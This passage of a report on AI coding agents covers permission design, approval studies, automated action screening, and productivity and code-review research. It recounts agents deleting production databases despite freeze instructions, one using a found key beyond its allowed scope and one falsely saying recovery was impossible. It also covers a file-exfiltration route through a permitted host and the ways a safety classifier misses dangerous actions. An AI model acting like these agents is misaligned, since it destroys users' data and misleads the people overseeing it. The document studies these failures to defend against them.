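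A coding agent usually needs private code, and much of the documentation and software it reads comes from strangers. Willison therefore considers the agent's ability to send data out the easiest of the three to remove. A list of permitted hosts blocks leaks only if outsiders can't collect data from any host on it. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor found that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could send files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service, which was a permitted host.

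Cutting the outward channel doesn't prevent an injected instruction from deleting files, so the agent still needs an isolated environment and limited credentials.

### Three incidents

The best-known incident happened in July 2025 at Replit, whose agent builds and runs applications for its users. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had spent nine days using the agent to build an application for SaaStr, a community for software businesses. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had not realised that development and the live application shared a single database. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but the agent deleted the database, including records of more than 1,200 executives.

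Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but he restored the data himself. The agent also said it had "panicked", but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, especially when it has just been wrong about the backups. Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and production (the live system that customers use), better recovery tools and a mode for planning without making changes. Replit's documentation now describes an agent that reads production data through a read-only copy.

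In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

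Railway hosted the database, and Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a key on the user's computer that gave access to the whole Railway account, and used it to delete the storage volume. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used the programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately. The backups also seemed to be gone. Railway recovered the data, extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface, and said it would make the scope of each key clearer.

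The third case, from December 2025, is disputed. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blames "user error" and says the event affected one cost-reporting service in one region. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorization by default, but that the engineer had a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since required peer review for production access. The two accounts are compatible, because a narrower role could have prevented the deletion whether a person or an agent chose it.

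In all three cases, the agent seems to have had more access than anyone intended. At Replit and PocketOS, the developers had also relied on written prohibitions. Agents likewise failed to follow explicit instructions in 56 of the reports that Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected. In 28 of those, the instruction had dropped out of the agent's context.

Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm in their reports was at least partly unrecoverable. People are more likely to publicise serious losses, so this figure doesn't apply to agent mistakes in general.

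### Do people notice a dangerous request?

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

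The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers might be more careful on their own projects. Anthropic also ran the study to support a product change. But other research supports the same conclusion. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions this way, so approval may be least careful where agents have the most freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure, so a tool shouldn't treat them as a sign of growing trust.

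People can miss a dangerous action even when they are paying attention, because each step may look reasonable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor, which seems fine unless the person reviewing the request knows that the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

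They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, in office tasks such as email and purchasing.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's rules and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

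More information helped, although the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the consequence stated, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They might miss more at work, where unsafe requests are rare and nobody has asked them to look for any.

People scrutinize plans more than single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the rejection rate doesn't show how often they detect a dangerous one.

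### Screening actions automatically

Another option is to have a model examine the requests. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default on most of its plans in August 2026, lets the agent read files and edit the project without a check. A classifier model examines riskier steps, such as shell commands, and allows or blocks them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions.

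When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer method. An unattended run ends after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and the nightly job could record that ending as BLOCKED.

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. It missed 116, and the testers refused only six of those, so also requiring their approval would have helped very little. The classifier did somewhat worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. On ordinary work, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions.

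Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without the screening, so the result mostly shows that the models themselves resisted. The testing company had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who adapted them to the newer ones might do better.

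Willison accepts that screening is better than constant requests for approval but wants more independent evidence. He doubts it could recognise a harmless-looking command that installs a malicious package. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends an isolated environment, and the company advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

### Asking only when nobody can undo the action

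| Policy | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | A person may know something the software doesn't | It stops unattended work, and people approve most dangerous requests |
| Screen actions automatically | It runs all night without tiring | It misses some dangerous actions and can misjudge consent |
| Approve only irreversible actions | Each request can get proper attention | Somebody must identify those actions in advance |

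None of these studies tested the third policy directly. The decline over long sessions suggests that fewer requests would help, but people missed most of the dangerous commands even early on, so each request must also explain the command's consequences. "Delete the live customer database and its backups, with no way to recover them" is much easier to judge than a command containing the volume's ID number.

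Whether an action is irreversible depends on the system. The same deletion was reversible on Railway's website but permanent through its API. Adding an undo period means fewer decisions need a person. Zhong, Liao and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without the file system and interrupted the user less. Undoing changes can't make a leaked secret private again, so the agent still needs network limits.

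Something outside the agent also needs to enforce the approval rule. If the agent holds a key that can delete production data, it can use that key without asking, even if its prompt tells it to ask first. A separate service should hold the key and use it only after a person has approved that exact action.

### Permissions for the nightly repair

Nobody is awake to answer a request at two in the morning, so the nightly job should have no approval prompts. The harness either permits an action or makes it impossible. If the agent needs to do something the harness doesn't permit, the job ends as BLOCKED and leaves a request for someone to review in the morning.

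| Action | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit the program's code | Yes, in a disposable copy | The harness can discard the copy |
| Edit the tests or their settings | No | The agent could weaken its own check |
| Use a database | Only a temporary one with invented data | There are no customer records to lose or leak |
| Install packages | Only versions the project already uses, from an approved source | A new package could contain malicious code |
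| Use the internet | Only the model's service and the package source, through a gateway that accepts only the job's own account | The agent can't send private code elsewhere |
| Open a pull request | The harness does this after the tests pass | The agent needs no key to the shared repository |
| Merge, release or change production | No; a person does this | A mistake could reach customers |
| Delete shared data or backups | No; a person does this | It may be impossible to undo |

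The job also has its usual $20 limit. Automatic screening can add a second barrier, but these restrictions should hold even if the screening approves everything. The team should test the restrictions by trying each forbidden action with harmless data. The team should also be careful about running the agent's code on a machine that holds production keys, even for tests, because the code would have access to those keys.

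### Keep irreversible actions out of the agent's reach

An unattended agent should have only the access its task needs, in an environment the team could lose without serious harm. It can work freely in that environment, but software should screen any action that affects other systems. An irreversible action needs a person's approval, a plain statement of its consequence, and a credential that the agent doesn't hold.

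A team that gives its agent broad access risks the kind of failure that Replit and PocketOS suffered, in which one mistaken command destroys live data. Requiring approval at every step may not prevent this, because a person who clicks "yes" out of habit can approve the same command, which is then recorded as authorised.

It is still unclear how reliably people would judge a small number of serious requests. Researchers could test this by having developers work for several weeks on realistic copies of their own systems, with dangerous requests appearing as rarely as they do in practice. The study would compare approval of every step, automatic screening alone, and screening with approval for irreversible actions. For each, researchers would count the harmful actions that got through, the useful ones that were blocked and the time people spent. If people caught most of the dangerous requests,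 one informed approval might be enough. If they missed many, teams would need a second approver or a mandatory delay, and should keep agents away from any system without a dependable way to undo mistakes.

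## Does the software hold up, and can people keep up with it?

Whether human review is worth the delay depends on what happens to agent-written code afterwards. Researchers have measured four outcomes: how quickly developers finish a task, whether a project accepts the change, whether the code stays easy to repair and extend, and whether anyone understands it. An agent can improve one of these and worsen another.

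### Feeling faster and being faster

The best-known speed trial is now mainly of historical interest. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

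Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, according to working times the developers had recorded themselves.

The developers in the trial worked on large, mature projects they already knew very well, and the models they used are now several generations old. They worked alongside the AI instead of leaving it to run overnight. The result is weak evidence about the speed of current agents, but it is a good reason to distrust anyone's feeling that they have become faster.

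METR, which ran that trial, began a larger one with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reports these estimates, where a minus sign means AI saved time.

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

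METR considers the later figures unreliable, mostly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and did something else while waiting, so they could not say how long each task had taken.

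The missing people and tasks are probably those that gain most from AI, so the true time saving is probably larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The reanalysis could not include tasks that nobody submitted.

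Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's own impressions, which misled developers in the first trial. In a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed.

A newer study design gives everyone the same task and varies only the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This pilot suggests that newer models can save a lot of time on work with a clear numerical goal. Every participant used AI, so the pilot can't show the total gain from using it.

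### More code than finished software

Even a large gain in coding speed may produce only a small gain in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. It measured the combined effects of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work unattended.

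| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have adopted them just as they became busier. Demirer and colleagues checked for this in several ways, including by applying the same method to tools that don't use AI. They had little direct information about quality, but they found that the number of new applications in the big app stores rose while total use of new applications in their first three months did not.

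Their explanation is that code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights chosen for illustration, shows what this implies:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1 and human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, tripling it by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. To raise output by more than that, a team has to speed up the human work or hand some of it to machines.

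Company data show a similar pattern. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared software activity at 718 firms before and after they adopted AI tools, using differences in adoption dates. In the August version, agents raised the amount of code by 30%. They had no statistically significant effect on completed work, measured by tasks that teams marked as resolved, and the data ruled out a gain above 12%.

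Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that a November revision, with data up to August 2026, raised the estimated gain in resolved tasks to 13.7%, which is borderline significant. Pull requests rose by 35.7%. Newer agents may explain some of the difference between versions, but the sample of firms also changed. In both versions, the extra code led reviewers to take longer and make more comments.

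### What a merge shows

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub, using data collected in 2025. Projects merged 71% of them overall, but Codex wrote almost two thirds of the sample and had a merge rate of 83%, compared with 51% for the other four agents combined. Merge rates also varied by type of work, with projects merging 84% of documentation changes, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of changes meant to improve performance.

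A rejection often says little about the code. Ehsani and colleagues read 562 rejected pull requests and looked for the main reason.

| Main reason for rejection | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Nobody meaningfully reviewed it | 228 |
| Another pull request already did the same work | 142 |
| It failed the automated build or tests | 99 |
| The code was wrong or incomplete | 34 |
| Other reasons, such as an unwanted feature | 59 |

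A merge is also weak evidence of quality. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, cite a finding that 61% of agent pull requests have no recorded human review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) mentions a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a poor indicator of the quality of the resulting code. It also notes that, before agents existed, a contributor's history with a project improved the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. The merged version isn't always entirely the agent's work, either. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that, in a sample of 717 pull requests, 15.4% of the merged ones had needed explicit reviewer involvement.

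In a more controlled test, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who wrote them. The maintainers came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% acceptance would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

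The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors normally revise their work after a review. METR expects better instructions would fix many of the faults. The newest model tested was also more than a year old by December 2026. The study still gives people a reason to read changes that pass the tests, because the maintainers found functional faults as well as untidy code.

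### Repairs after the merge

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed merged pull requests for 30 days and looked for later changes that repaired them. They compared pull requests from agents and people in popular open-source projects over the same months of 2025. Two of the researchers checked a sample of possible repairs by hand, and a model labelled the rest. A researcher then rechecked a sample of the repairs the model had identified and found that 90% were genuine.

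| | Agent merges | Human merges |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests followed | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Later needed a verified repair | 3.7% | 2.3% |

That is about 13 extra repairs for every 1,000 merges. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' work as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of task, so the difference isn't necessarily due to worse coding. Most of the agents' work also predates the models that developers use now.

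For 70% of the repairs to agent-written code, the agent that wrote the code also opened the repair. This somewhat supports Huntley's expectation that agents will maintain what they write. But it doesn't show that the agents noticed the faults themselves, because a person could have found them and asked for the repairs.

Woodruff reports that at the companies Chen and Stratton studied, the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly after they began using agents. People at those companies still did most of the reviewing, and they spent longer on it. The contrast with open source is weak evidence that human review catches faults, because bug reports and repairs are different measures and the companies and open-source projects differ in many other ways. Woodruff adds that companies that pay to analyse their engineering work are probably more disciplined than most, and that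 the data don't include outages.

### Code that gets harder to change

Thirty days is too short to show whether a design is deteriorating. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests for deterioration by having agents repeatedly extend their own code. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 built a command-line program in eight stages. The main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the code, rose at every stage, from 13 to 92.

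Much of the growth came from duplication. Users can often write an option in two ways, such as `--port 80` or `--port=80`. The first version used a standard library to read its options. By the eighth stage, the agent had replaced the library with its own code, which handled the two forms separately for each of seven options, although a single shared function could have handled them all.

This function shows how a program can get worse while gaining features. It is a single example, printed to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often agents write such code. A person who reads each change might object when the second option repeats the code for the first, but someone who doesn't read the code until after the eighth stage faces a much larger repair.

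Evidence from real projects is mixed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite one study in which 22.7% of the agent-introduced problems that static analysers detected were still in the latest version of the code. In another, people and agents modified agent-written code less often than human-written code, but a larger share of the modifications to it were corrections. Fewer modifications could mean that the code is sound or that developers avoid touching it.

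### What developers learn when AI writes the code

Researchers have measured understanding less often than speed. The most direct measurement comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised experiment at Anthropic by Shen and Tamkin (2026). They asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with a Python library that was new to them, then tested their knowledge of the library. Developers who could use an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who wrote the code by hand. Among developers with the assistant, those who asked it to explain ideas tended to learn more than those who had it do the work.

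The participants used a chat assistant for a short time and took the test immediately afterwards. They were also learning something new, and a senior engineer who delegates routine work may lose less understanding than they did. The experiment supports Osmani's concern that developers can finish work without understanding it, but it doesn't show how much a team forgets about its own software after a year of delegation.

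This matters for review because reviewers rely on what they already know. Woodruff reports that in the revised company data, someone already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. If developers become familiar with code mainly by writing it, a team that delegates most of its writing may gradually run short of qualified reviewers. Reading changes carefully could replace some of that experience, but none of these studies tested whether it does. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues mention research in which developers felt less ownership of code as agents became more autonomous, and that weaker sense of ownership may make careful reading less likely.

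### How many changes a team can review

Suppose five developers can each spend six hours a week on reviews, 30 hours in total. Before they used agents, the team submitted 40 changes a week, and each took half an hour to review. The table applies the increases Woodruff reports from the revised company study, which were 35.7% more pull requests and 58.5% more active review time per pull request.

| | Before agents | With agents |
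|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted per week | 40 | 54 |
| Review time per change | 30 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Review hours needed | 20 | 43 |
| Review hours available | 30 | 30 |
| Changes reviewed | 40 | 38 |

The team now writes more code but accepts slightly fewer changes than before. The queue grows by 16 changes a week, so more than 60 are waiting after a month.

This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a review can remain active while nobody is reading. Woodruff reports Chen and Stratton's estimate that labour spent on review rose by 43.4% while labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%. On that basis the team would need about 29 hours for review, which it barely has. The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions, so a team close to its limit should measure the hours it actually spends on review.

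The faster a team produces code, the sooner it reaches the limit of what people can check. Lopopolo reports that engineers on an OpenAI project each merged an average of 3.5 pull requests a day. At 48 minutes apiece, reading that many would take each engineer almost three hours a day. Human review was optional on the project, but people still had to check that the product worked, and Lopopolo says their capacity for this became the bottleneck.

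### Will better models and automatic cleanup solve this?

Supporters of less human review expect better models to write better code, and there is some evidence that they do. In METR's study of maintainers, the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. But scores on the automated tests rose about 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers. That difference is only weakly significant and disappears when only the leading models are compared, so it is unclear whether the gap is growing. Better models can also submit more changes, which increases the total reading even if each change needs less.

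Enforcing architectural rules is a good way to counter the kind of decay in the SlopCodeBench example. A linter could reject any function with a complexity above 20, forcing the agent to reorganise the code before continuing. Automatic cleanup like OpenAI's could then find duplicated code that the linter missed. These measures work best for problems that can be described as rules, and an agent could still satisfy the complexity limit by splitting a confusing function into several confusing pieces. Neither measure produces an explanation of why the program behaves as it does, which matters if a person ever has to take over from the agents.

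Automated reviewers could ease the bottleneck, but they have not yet done so in most companies. By the November revision, 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. Woodruff describes a simulation by Chen and Stratton of how review speed affects software output. If review keeps improving at its present pace, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%. These figures come from a model of the industry and are not tested forecasts.

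Woodruff worries that such figures will tempt managers to make review look faster, for example by setting a target for the time to merge. The recorded time would fall whether reviewers got better tools or stopped reading the code.

### Match the agent's output to the time for review

Changes should be small. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes research in which, for every agent studied, larger pull requests were less likely to be merged. In the study of later repairs, a merge with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a repair. Larger changes often involve harder tasks, so splitting a change may not remove all the extra risk, but it lets a reviewer reject one part without holding up the rest.

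A team that can't read every change can start with those that are high-risk under Osmani's rule. It should then read changes that took many attempts or commits, and put bug fixes and performance work ahead of documentation. It should also read a random sample of the rest, because otherwise it won't know whether its automatic checks still work.

The number of changes the agent makes should depend on how much review time is left. If the five developers need 20 of their 30 weekly review hours for one another's changes, they have 10 hours for the agent's, which is enough for 12 changes at 48 minutes each. The nightly repair job can apply a simpler limit before it starts.

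```
waiting = this job's pull requests that nobody has reviewed
if waiting >= 3: stop as BLOCKED ("please review these first")
```

New loops can start even more gradually. Lulla and colleagues describe a community guide in which a loop only reports its findings at first, and runs unattended only after its check has proved reliable.

A team that lets agents produce more changes than it can review will either build up a queue of unread changes or approve changes without reading them. The queue delays useful work, and the longer a change waits, the more likely it is to conflict with newer code. Approval without reading is harder to notice, because every change still has a person's approval on record. The team may discover the problem only when something breaks and nobody can explain the code.

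It is still unclear how much careful human reading improves software written by current agents. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning similar parts of real projects to two review policies for a year. Under one, people would read every change. Under the other, teams would rely on automated checks, enforced architecture and human review of a small sample of changes. Researchers would count serious faults, measure how long later changes took, and ask developers to predict how the software would behave in unfamiliar cases. They would also need to have developers repair some faults without an agent. If the mostly unread code was as reliable and as easy to change, most teams could reserve human review for high-risk work. If it became slower or riskier to change, teams would have to treat reading as a necessary part of producing software.
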